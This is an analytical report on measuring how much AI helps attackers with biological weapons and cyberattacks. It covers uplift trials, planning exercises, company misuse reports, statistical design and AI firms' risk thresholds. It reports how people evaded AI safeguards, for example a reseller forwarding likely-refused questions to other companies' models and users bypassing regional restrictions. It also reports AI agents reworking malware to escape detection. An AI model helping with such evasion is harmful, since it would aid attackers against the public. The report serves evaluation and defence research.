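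Several features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or hide what they were doing. The models' safety filters were off. The tasks were separate, so nobody had to combine them into one project, and in places they were simpler than the real work. These features helped both groups, and again their effect on uplift is uncertain. METR reasonably concludes that researchers do not yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real effect.

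### How far have the results aged?

Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and its result is no longer a good estimate of how much current AI can help a novice. Four new leading models came out during the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back and handle badly written questions better. Since wrong advice accounted for many of the failures, a repeat of the trial could well show a larger effect.

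The result for people without AI has stayed more useful. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how often novices could do this work with the internet alone, and 6.6% is now a baseline for later comparisons. After seeing the results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They may have over-corrected, since AI benchmark scores have often risen faster than forecasters expected.

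There appears to be no published laboratory trial with models from 2026. The newer evidence comes from written work, tests of models alone and company judgements. In Anthropic's virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview, participants averaged about a third fewer critical failures than those who used the earlier Opus 4.6, but nobody produced a complete protocol, according to *Section 2*. In June 2026, Anthropic said it thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This assessment is much more serious than anything in the mid-2025 laboratory results, and it concerns people with far more skill and money than Active Site's novices.

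Tests of the newest models still do not include physical laboratory work. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model highly capable on biology benchmarks, but not distinctly better than its predecessors. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) notes that OpenAI's system card for the same model includes a simulated test of how much laboratory work it could carry out alone. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) uses raw data from 100 routine tasks, because tests built from the clean charts in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. Raw data should make the benchmark more realistic, but the model still only has to interpret it.

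METR puts the cost of Active Site's human trial at $1.9 million, between its figures for two leading biology benchmarks. It says that people who can run such a trial are scarcer than the money for one, and Active Site's took four people more than a year. Since companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, METR proposes separate trials about every six months to check the faster tests. This would work only for models whose safeguards the developer can still tighten after release. METR also advises companies to build those safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed.

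The other large gap is evidence on experts. Company planning trials have included them, but there seems to be no published trial of how AI affects their laboratory work. METR expects such trials to be substantially harder, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that novice uplift is the wrong measure of catastrophic risk because AI will bring experts to a dangerous level first. That is plausible for the most difficult attacks, where a novice might remain far from success even with a great deal of help, but novices still matter because there are so many more of them.

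## Does recorded misuse look like the misuse in exercises?

How much novices matter depends partly on how many of them would attempt an attack. Trials and exercises can't measure this because they recruit their participants, so the evidence has to come from records of real attacks and from misuse that AI companies have detected.

### Thirty-six biological attacks

Mouton and colleagues took a base rate from the Global Terrorism Database, which records 209,706 attacks over 50 years. Of these, 36 involved a biological weapon, or about 0.017%. (Their RAND report misprints the figure as 0.0001%, about 170 times too low.) The median number of deaths in the 36 attacks was zero and the average was 0.25, so together they killed about nine people.

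Mouton and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that biological attacks are hard to carry out. That is plausible, but the same figures would appear if few terrorists wanted a biological weapon, or if the police usually stopped those who did. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how many groups tried. Getting as far as an attack is easy if 36 of 40 groups managed it, but very hard if only 36 of 4,000 did.

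The record also gives only an imprecise estimate of how often rare events happen. If mass-casualty biological attacks occurred on average once every 17 years, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 50 years, so the record cannot rule out a risk of that size.

An effect of AI would also be slow to show up in the record. At the historical rate, we would expect 3.6 biological attacks in five years. If AI doubled that rate, we would expect about seven, but there is about a 7% chance of seven or more even at the historical rate. If seven did occur, researchers would still have to show that AI was the reason.

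The count also leaves out attempts that nobody noticed. In 1990 the cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed what it hoped was a biological weapon near the Japanese parliament and an airport. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, nobody appears to have fallen ill and the authorities noticed nothing, so a list of attacks compiled the following year could not have included it. Failed attacks are the easiest to miss, so such lists probably understate how often people try and overstate how often an attempt hurts someone.

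### Obstacles that Aum Shinrikyo faced

One of RAND's four scenarios had players act as a doomsday cult, which makes the Aum Shinrikyo cult a useful comparison. Much of what is known about its biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), which drew on interviews with cult members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, calls it the most extensive non-state biological programme discovered so far.

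By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and the head of its biological work had studied virology at doctoral level. Its biological attacks still failed, though it killed people with the nerve agent sarin, including on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Lack of practical skill was part of the problem. Danzig said that the work requires a "hands-on feel" for growing bacteria, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), and the head of the programme had little experience with bacteria. But many of the cult's difficulties came from being a secret organisation with an erratic leader:

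- It avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably because investigators could have traced a purchase, and this made the work harder.
- In 1990 the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know about the weapons, but the cult assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its facilities. It did not revive the biological programme until 1992.
- The revival seems to have depended on the whims of the leader, Shoko Asahara. The cult also spent time on ideas such as earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space.
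- When tests on animals showed no effect, the cult used the material anyway.

RAND's teams had seven weeks, a fixed goal and no reason to fear a raid. If obstacles like Aum's usually stop real groups, better plans will add less to the danger than we would infer from the scores. An AI system could have told Aum that its material did not work, but the cult already had evidence of this from its own tests. AI might also help in a way that a planning score would not measure, by replacing some of a group's specialists and so leaving fewer people who might talk to the police. A three-person team in an exercise does not face that risk.

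Researchers disagree about how far to generalise from Aum. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argued that the cult's failure despite money, staff and motivation suggests biological weapons may be far harder to make than many had claimed. Bleek, writing after the interviews, agrees that the difficulties are often understated, but thinks the cult's bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task, so a more disciplined group might do better. Bleek also notes that the cult persisted through repeated failures, which an exercise with one deadline and one final plan cannot represent.

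Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were meant to trick groups like his into wasting their time. This is only one man's opinion, but it suggests that attackers pay attention to public claims about which weapons are easy to make. Exercises that publicise such claims could influence which weapons attackers choose.

### How attackers have used AI

AI companies now regularly report on people they catch misusing their models, and the 2025 reports mostly describe attackers using AI to do familiar work faster. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that attackers added AI to their existing routines rather than building new ones around it. For example, a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, wanted to use AI to work more efficiently and make fewer errors. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* reports that in early 2025, state-sponsored hackers used Google's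 Gemini models to fix code and research software flaws, but mostly failed to get past the models' safeguards or gain new offensive abilities.

That changed within about a year. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described malware that used AI to alter its behaviour during live attacks. By May 2026, Google had found an attacker with a tool for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and believed AI had helped develop the tool.

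The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used its Claude models to develop malicious software. Only 6.5% had used them to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, which usually happens late in an attack.

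Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes attackers who gave AI much more of the work. A spy group that Anthropic links to Russia had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and rebuild any malware the products caught. Criminals who had broken into a software company took login data for more than 40 of its corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

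The five biological cases Anthropic described were very different. All involved working scientists, and Anthropic did not assert that any of them intended harm. Some were studying how to alter dangerous viruses, and others were working on toxins that might also lead to medicines. They used Claude to plan studies, analyse data and write. One had it draft a complete grant application in about an hour. Anthropic was concerned because the research could also serve a weapons programme, several of the projects had state support, and the users had evaded the company's regional restrictions.

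| | Attackers in planning exercises | Anthropic's biological cases | Reported cyber cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who they are | Novices, terrorist groups, a cult, a private military company | Working scientists | Criminals, activists, government spies |
| Goal | Mass harm, assigned by the organisers | Research with both beneficial and harmful uses | Money, secrets, political influence |
| Main use of AI | Finding information and writing a plan | Study design, data analysis, writing | Writing code and, in the most serious cases, carrying out the attack |
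| Access to AI | A model that the organisers provide | Often through resellers or disguised locations | Stolen accounts, resellers, several companies' models |

The scientists in Anthropic's five biological cases already had training, colleagues and, in some cases, apparent access to laboratories and viruses. None of the cases involved a novice, a terrorist group or a lone extremist, the attackers that exercises usually assume. A trial in which beginners write a plan provides little evidence about how much AI would help such scientists.

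Many recorded users also use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, a reseller automatically sent questions to other companies' models when Claude was likely to refuse them. For such users, comparing one model with internet search alone may overstate what that model adds.

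In a weapons case in the Anthropic report, the users had feedback from a real test, which written plans lack. A group in Yemen used several copies of Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

### What the companies cannot see

A company can report only the misuse it detects on its own service, so its records omit people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. Suppose 1,000 careless attackers and 100 careful ones use its chatbot, and the company catches 60% of the careless ones but only 5% of the careful ones. Its records will show 600 careless attackers and five careful ones. Careful attackers make up 9% of the real group but less than 1% of the recorded one.

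The absence of terrorists from Anthropic's biological cases is only weak evidence that none are using AI. There may have been none, or they may have hidden their purpose, or been refused and gone elsewhere. Anthropic considers open malicious intent a sign that a user is unsophisticated. It also says that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence of potential misuse of its platform for biological weapons, so the absence of terrorists from earlier reports is even weaker evidence.

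Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says those in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably favours heavy users. Neither collection can show what share of all users or attackers behaves this way. Anthropic was less selective when it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

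Trends are hard to interpret too. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of their study and 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Their risk score also adds up several kinds of concern and does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so the rise does not mean that attacks became 1.7 times as harmful.

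Other sources can fill some of these gaps. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws partly on investigations of break-ins, which can identify attackers who never used a Google model. Governments and United Nations panels have traditionally uncovered weapons programmes through evidence from recovered hardware and public sources, which does not depend on an AI company noticing a suspicious conversation.

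Even a complete record of misuse would not measure uplift, because it would not show what the same people could have done without AI. Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and some cases suggest that small teams can now do what once took many skilled people. But other cases involved people who might have done much of the work without AI, including a computing student who had interned at a security company.

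### Why cyber evidence is different

For cyberattacks, researchers can measure uplift fairly directly. They can build a replica of a company's network, give AI to some participants at random, and record how many break in and how long they take. This puts nobody outside the experiment at risk. No adjudicator has to guess whether a plan would work, because researchers can see whether participants reached the protected data. Attackers use replicas too. One group in Anthropic's report had AI write tools for exploiting software flaws and test them on laboratory copies of the target products.

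A replica still leaves things out, such as an employee who notices something odd or the fear of arrest. But cyber incidents are frequent enough that researchers can check the results against them. If a trial found that AI halved the time between a break-in and the theft of data, investigators could see whether that time had also fallen in real cases. The check would be imperfect, because many other things affect that time. In biology, researchers can safely test only harmless substitutes for parts of the task, and 36 attacks in 50 years are too few to check an estimate against.

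Frequent incidents also help organisers write realistic scenarios. Zhang notes that the standard frameworks for describing cyberattacks are based on attackers' observed behaviour. These frameworks can lag behind what attackers currently do. Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 actions in their data to one such framework, but it had no category for an AI agent running an attack by itself, the behaviour that most distinguished the highest-risk attackers.

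Researchers can measure how much AI helps a hacker, so an exercise in which experts discuss the question adds little to an estimate. The exception is an attack so severe that it has few or no precedents, such as one that cuts off a country's electricity for weeks. Records of such attacks are as scarce as records of biological attacks, and a replica of one company's network would not show how the damage spreads.

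### What exercises add about defenders

Exercises can help show what the victims' managers would decide, which replica networks and threat reports reveal little about. In one of Anthropic's cases, attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A company could run an exercise with its own staff on that timeline to find out whether anyone with the authority to shut the systems down could be reached in time.

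Other recorded cases involve equally difficult decisions. Attackers who had broken into an energy company claimed that they could control electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Managers would then have to decide whether to believe the claim, whether to switch the chargers off and what to tell customers. An activist hacker tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would let the attack start again, which could defeat a response plan that relies only on restoring from backup. Several intrusions reached their final victims through software suppliers, a route that lawmakers in the CSIS exercise had also left exposed.

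Biological exercises could also draw on the record by starting earlier. Dark Winter began after people had fallen ill. In 1993, residents near an Aum building complained about a foul smell, and the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. An exercise that began with those complaints could show whether today's police and health officials would know who should test the samples and who should receive the results.

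## What would an exercise need in order to give valid evidence?

A single run of an exercise can reveal that police and health officials do not know who should test a suspicious sample, but measuring how much AI helps an attacker takes a far more controlled design. Researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights tried such a design in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They had 527 non-experts write attack plans, some with an unreleased AI model and others with only an internet search engine. Nobody carried out a plan. The study got several things right that earlier exercises missed, and its weaknesses show what a better one would add.

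### Fix the question and the comparison

Organisers who choose their measure after seeing the scores can usually find one that favours the answer they want. Gupta and colleagues set their criteria beforehand. AI had to improve at least one measure of plan quality by at least 10% of that measure's range. The improvement had to be statistically significant and appear in two comparisons, one for people who wrote a plan with AI from the start and one for people who used AI to revise a plan they had written without it.

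A rule that requires two comparisons to both detect an effect can miss real uplift, even if the rule was fixed in advance. If each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the two are independent, both will detect it only 64% of the time. The rule also excludes cases where AI helps in only one of the two ways, although one is enough for an attacker. Kelly and colleagues recommend choosing a single main outcome and writing down how AI is supposed to help and how the study might fail.

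Random assignment removes the most basic threat to internal validity, that the people with AI were better planners to begin with. But the conditions being compared must also differ only in access to AI, and in the revision test they also differed in working time. Gupta and colleagues compared each person's second-day plan with their first-day plan, so the improvement includes whatever four more hours of work would have achieved without AI. Another group that revised its plans without AI would have separated the effect of AI from the effect of extra time.

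*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a condition in which the AI model does the task alone. If the model scores as well alone as with a human partner, the humans may be doing little more than passing on its answers.

Keeping a comparison group away from AI is becoming harder. When METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, more of them declined to take part because they did not want to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. It concluded that it had probably underestimated the speed-up. Organisers of an attack-planning exercise set the task themselves, so players cannot hold tasks back, but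 they can still refuse to join, drop out or cheat. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested lending participants restricted laptops and letting them admit to cheating afterwards without penalty.

### Let teams ignore the AI

Teams with AI should be free not to use it. In the workshop that CSET co-organised, experts playing attackers decided that an AI capability would complicate their plans. Requiring them to use it would have hidden this.

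The main analysis should then compare teams by whether the organisers gave them access to AI, regardless of whether they used it. Kelly and colleagues recommend this, with a separate estimate for the teams that used AI as a check on the main result. If half the teams with access use AI and it adds one point to their scores, access adds half a point on average. This average is the relevant figure for a company deciding whether to release a model, as long as real attackers would make the same choice about using AI as the players did. Comparing users with non-users would bring back the problem that random assignment solved, because the strongest teams may see no need for AI.

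### Vary the scenario and the players

With only one scenario, nobody can tell whether AI would help as much if the attackers had less money or more time. Organisers can write versions of the scenario that differ in a single assumption and give each version to teams with and without AI. RAND's four scenarios each had teams of both kinds, but the scenarios differed in many ways. Exercises for officials can use the same approach. Some groups could hear that the attackers had used AI, while others heard about an identical attack without it. With enough groups, a consistent difference in their decisions would come from the mention of AI.

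An exercise with varied players can show who benefits from AI. Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum level of training for most types of weapon, and tried to spread people with AI experience evenly across the groups. They left out experts, partly because they thought experts' existing ability would inflate the measured effect. Random assignment prevents this by putting experts in both groups. Their better reason was that company policies often focus on whether AI enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat. But without experts, the study does not cover people like the scientists in Anthropic's biological cases.

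An exercise needs many participants to show whether AI helps novices more than experts. Kelly and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many participants as detecting a single effect of the same size.

### Test the adjudicators

Adjudicators who know which plans involved AI may mark them up or down for that reason. Gupta and colleagues' facilitators removed remarks such as "the LLM told me", and all planners filled in the same form in the first person. Using the same form also makes it harder for a distinctive style to earn marks. Organisers can check whether such measures worked by asking adjudicators to guess which teams had AI. If half the plans involved AI, about 50 correct guesses out of 100 would be reassuring, but 75 would mean adjudicators could often tell.

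Blind adjudicators can still be wrong. In the Amazon study, specialists in the science and specialists in terrorism and security estimated each plan's overall chance of causing mass casualties. For the biological plans written with AI, the scientists' average was 2.6% and the security specialists' was 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues used the scientists' average, which was below the 4% limit they had derived from past plots, although the security specialists' average was far above it.

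Test cases with known answers would help show which panel deserves more trust. Organisers could mix in plans for harmless tasks that someone has already attempted, including some that failed because of a particular mistake. In the invented museum exercise, these could be disguised plans from real art thefts. If the detectives rated the failures as highly as the successes, their scores for the students' plans would mean little. A panel should have to pass such a test, but passing isn't enough to establish that its scores are valid, since a harmless task may call for different knowledge.

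The exercise as a whole needs a similar check. One extra group could get help from a human specialist instead of AI. If even the specialist's help did not raise that group's scores, a finding that AI made no difference might only mean that the exercise could not detect the effect of useful help.

The difficulty of the task also affects what an exercise can detect. Romero-Severson and colleagues want a task that almost nobody in the comparison group can finish, because no uplift can appear if most people succeed anyway. Such a task suits a search for a dramatic effect but makes a moderate one hard to detect. Detecting a doubling of the success rate from 5% to 10% takes about 430 people per group, while detecting a doubling from 20% to 40% takes about 80. Scoring the intermediate steps as well recovers some of the lost information.

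### Record predictions and report null results

Before play begins, the sponsor, the adjudicators and some outside experts should write down the result they expect and what they would conclude from it. One of the researchers in Paskov and colleagues' study proposed something similar. Without such a record, a company could dismiss a large gain as artificial and treat a small one as reassuring, and nobody could show that it had changed its standard.

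Public registration could reveal sensitive details of a misuse study. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose that national AI safety institutes keep a secure register and have independent reviewers check each design before data collection starts. Organisers should also report every outcome they planned to measure, including those where AI made no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks, and only one released its data.

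A claim that AI makes no important difference needs an equivalence test. The organisers decide in advance how large a gain must be to matter, then check whether the data rule out a gain that large. Suppose they choose half a point on RAND's nine-point scale. With 50 teams in each group and an observed gain of 0.1 points, the 90% confidence interval normally used for this test would run from about −0.2 to +0.4, so they could report that any gain was probably smaller than half a point. The 90% interval for RAND's 12 teams runs from about −1.05 to +0.6, which includes gains above half a point, so RAND could not have made that claim.

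### How many teams?

The usual formula for the number of teams in each group is:

> n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ effect²

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary between teams with the same access. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the exercise an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of the chosen size. RAND's team scores had an SD of about 0.89 within groups. To detect a half-point effect, organisers would therefore need:

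> 2 × 7.84 × 0.79 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 50 teams per group

RAND limited each member of a three-person team to 80 hours. At that limit, 100 teams would need 24,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person. Detecting a one-point effect would take two groups of about 13 teams each, or 6,240 hours.

Stricter standards require larger samples. Vaccaro and colleagues want a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, and Kelly and colleagues allow a false-alarm rate of only 0.5% for new claims.

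| Standard | False-alarm rate | Chance of detecting the effect | Teams per group, half-point effect | Teams per group, one-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 5% | 80% | 50 | 13 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | 5% | 95% | 83 | 21 |
| Kelly and colleagues' false-alarm rate | 0.5% | 80% | 85 | 22 |
| Both combined | 0.5% | 95% | 126 | 32 |

The two proposals cost nearly the same. For a decision about safeguards, organisers who can afford only one should choose Vaccaro and colleagues' standard, because missing a real effect is a worse error there than reporting a false one.

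All these numbers are rough, because RAND's 12 scores give only an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6, so detecting a half-point effect could take about 25 to 150 teams per group. A pilot exercise would narrow this range. Cheating also increases the number of teams needed. If a fifth of the comparison teams secretly used AI and benefited as much as the AI group, a half-point effect would shrink to 0.4 points, and organisers would need 78 teams per group instead of 50. Organisers can reduce the number by having everyone complete a short planning task beforehand. If scores on that task have a correlation of 0.6 with the final scores, adjusting for them cuts the number needed from 50 teams per group to 32.

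The formula uses the number of teams because each team writes one plan and receives one score. Team members share ideas and mistakes, so counting them separately would add no information. If an analyst entered each team's score three times, once per member, the standard error would be too small by a factor of √3, and the false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to about 26%.

Having people work alone produces more plans for the same effort. The 527 planners in the Amazon study together spent fewer than 4,000 hours in their sessions. But a lone planner doesn't represent an organised group well, so this design makes most sense when the attacker of interest also works alone.

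### Nine problems from practice

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 53 researchers they had approached, all with experience of uplift studies. Only one of the 16 was from an AI company. Seven of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed concerned misuse. Paskov and colleagues identified nine problems and a range of remedies. The last column of the table shows how the remedies apply to attack-planning exercises.

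| Problem | Remedies suggested | In an attack-planning exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A task covers only some routes to harm | Shared libraries of tasks | Applies; several scenarios help |
| AI is part of everyday tools, so a comparison group is hard to define | Shared conventions for comparison groups | Applies; organisers must also switch off AI answers in search engines |
| The right participants are hard to recruit | Studying staggered product releases; AI agents for pilot runs | Applies strongly, but a product release does not reveal who is planning an attack |
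| People differ in their skill with AI | Training; balancing the groups by skill | Applies |
| The model changes during the study | Access to a fixed version | Applies most to exercises that last weeks |
| People without AI obtain it or pick up ideas from those who have it | Separating the groups; monitoring devices | Easier to prevent in a one-day session |
| Participants know whether they have AI | Hiding this from graders and analysts | Organisers can blind the adjudicators but not the players |
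| Secrecy limits what researchers can publish | Advisory boards; fuller details for approved readers | Applies strongly |
| Results soon go out of date | Standard tasks, fixed model versions and clear baselines | Applies; organisers can repeat the same task with each new model |

Paskov and colleagues consider the changing model the only one of these problems distinctive to AI, since trials in other fields already face some version of the others. Their interviewees also suggested adjusting results statistically after a study, which can partly correct for dropouts or uneven groups but cannot make up for a missing comparison group.

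Kelly and colleagues' 33 guidelines for randomised trials of AI address many of the same problems. For example, researchers following them would give both groups the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the comparison group, so that the effect of better software is not mistaken for an effect of the AI. They would also measure participants' skill with AI before assigning them to groups, and disclose any support from the company whose model they are testing. The guidelines draw on long experience in fields such as medicine and economics, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies of AI.

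### What control costs

Tighter control usually makes an exercise less realistic. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who was studying cyberattacks, said, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" The Amazon study's main sessions lasted six hours, while RAND's teams had seven weeks. Because real attackers would have longer, Gupta and colleagues told graders not to penalise brief bullet points if they were fairly sure that the planner could have supplied the details with more time. The graders therefore had to judge what people might have written as well as what they wrote.

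Longer exercises also make cheating and model changes more likely, so a reasonable compromise would be to run many short sessions and a few long ones with the same task. If AI helps much less in the long sessions, the short ones are probably measuring time saved more than lasting advantage.

Secrecy makes it hard for others to repeat an exercise. This is a serious loss because repeated studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals, according to evidence cited by Kelly and colleagues. Organisers cannot publish attack plans, but they could let an independent body check the data and analysis in a secure setting. A second organisation could also repeat the exercise with new players and the same confidential materials.

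Using one version of the model throughout keeps a study consistent, but the developer may release a more capable model before the results are ready. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using benchmark scores to predict a new model's uplift, and running human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction crosses a set limit. There are too few human studies to do this reliably yet. For example, a formula fitted to five past results using five benchmarks could match every result exactly and still predict the next one badly.

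### Does standardising destroy discovery?

Many wargame designers would object that so much control removes what games do best, which is telling stories, according to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Story Right about Wargaming*. Mouton and colleagues, who ran RAND's randomised exercise, also warned that too much standardisation can produce "brittle solutions", meaning defences that work against the threats in the study but fail against those it overlooked.

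The objection holds when organisers want to find attack routes, gaps or questions they have not thought of, because players limited to a fixed list of moves cannot reveal them. Inkstick's *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* complains that players told to stay at one level of war soon stop doing so and spend hours on grand strategy. In an exploratory game, this may be the most useful thing they do, because it shows that the designers' question left out something the players thought important.

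The objection is much weaker when the aim is to measure uplift, partly because random assignment controls less than the critics fear. It only determines who gets AI, so teams can still plan however they like, as RAND's did. That freedom makes scores vary more. If it doubled the standard deviation, organisers would need about 200 teams per group instead of 50 to detect a half-point effect.

Few organisers could run that many games. They could instead run a few open games first and use the most plausible surprises from them to write narrower scenarios for the controlled comparison. They should recruit new players for the second stage, because anyone who played in the open games would already know which ideas had worked.

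## How should exercise findings enter AI risk thresholds?

After an attack-planning exercise, someone has to decide whether the scores justify stronger safeguards. Many AI companies make such decisions with capability thresholds. A company states a level of capability, collects evidence about whether a model has reached it, and commits to a response if it has. Zhang describes these policies as nested if-then commitments, because companies attach stricter responses to higher levels. A company might restrict a model to verified users at one level and withhold it from the public entirely at a higher one. Such policies became standard after an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, but it is still unclear whether companies will keep to them under pressure.

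According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful companies pause while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

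### How the thresholds differ

The table paraphrases the main biological and cyber thresholds. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current on 2 December. The OpenAI rows come from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Company and level | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, a potentially catastrophic weapon | No threshold | Not stated |
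| Anthropic, novel weapons | AI lets a well-resourced team do without a world-leading specialist of whom only hundreds exist | No threshold | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | AI gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | AI removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them | Tools available in 2021, for biology only |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | AI finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Not stated |
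| Google DeepMind | AI helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | AI helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | No generative AI |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to define their own measurable "risk tiers" instead of setting a common level. At least one tier must be one that the company's model has not reached. Companies must also test their models with methods at least as good as the state of the art, and the code's examples include human uplift studies and simulations. An attack-planning exercise can therefore count as evidence under the code, but each company decides what score would matter. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for the four risks that the code singles out: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful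 manipulation and loss of control.

These differences affect which exercises are relevant. A planning trial meant to match Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold should give its comparison group AI models from 2023. Anthropic's virology trials gave the comparison group only the internet, so the measured gain includes whatever the 2023 models would have contributed. OpenAI's 2021 baseline is becoming harder to reproduce, because even if organisers block AI during a study, participants keep what they have already learned from it.

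The lack of a cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy is surprising, since the company limits access to its Mythos models partly because of their hacking ability. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to warrant a threshold, but thinks the company has to deal with them in practice. In May, Anthropic (2026) revised its novel-weapons threshold to more closely track the threat it was worried about. thezvi objects that the new wording covers only AI that substitutes for scarce experts and leaves out other ways AI could help. OpenAI has cyber thresholds, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High one vague and warns that AI could greatly help human hackers long before it automates their work.

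Anthropic does not name the tests that would settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It says it cannot yet give highly specific detail, and asks for a strong argument based on all the evidence. Its chief executive and an official responsible for the policy make the final decision. It requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, such as when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that can automate AI research. OpenAI also combines test results with expert judgement. Its framework requires a company team to secure a model rated High before deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

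### Which levels have models reached?

Anthropic treats its most capable models as having crossed the known-weapons threshold but not the novel-weapons one, though it is becoming less sure about the latter. In June 2026 it called that judgement much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and it later concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, relies partly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

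OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, then gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating for cyberattacks. It later announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Companies increasingly act because they cannot rule out a capability, which is a much weaker finding than showing that a model has it. Anthropic added safeguards to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, for work relevant to novel weapons, even though it thought the model fell short of that threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* therefore proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how far AI has reduced particular obstacles. A planning trial would suit this purpose well, since a high score could lead to closer testing without proof that the model is dangerous.

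### Where exercises have informed a decision

The clearest case of exercise findings changing safeguards is the Amazon study of 527 planners. Gupta and colleagues report that its results led the company to add safeguards before release. Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4, together with other tests, also contributed to the company's adoption of stronger safeguards as a precaution.

Planning trials seem to have had less influence on the novel-weapons decisions, which rest mainly on experts' assessments of the models. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence thin. Only three experts gave feedback on how much the model could help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimated that human participants in one automated biology test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the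 model's score may understate what it can do.

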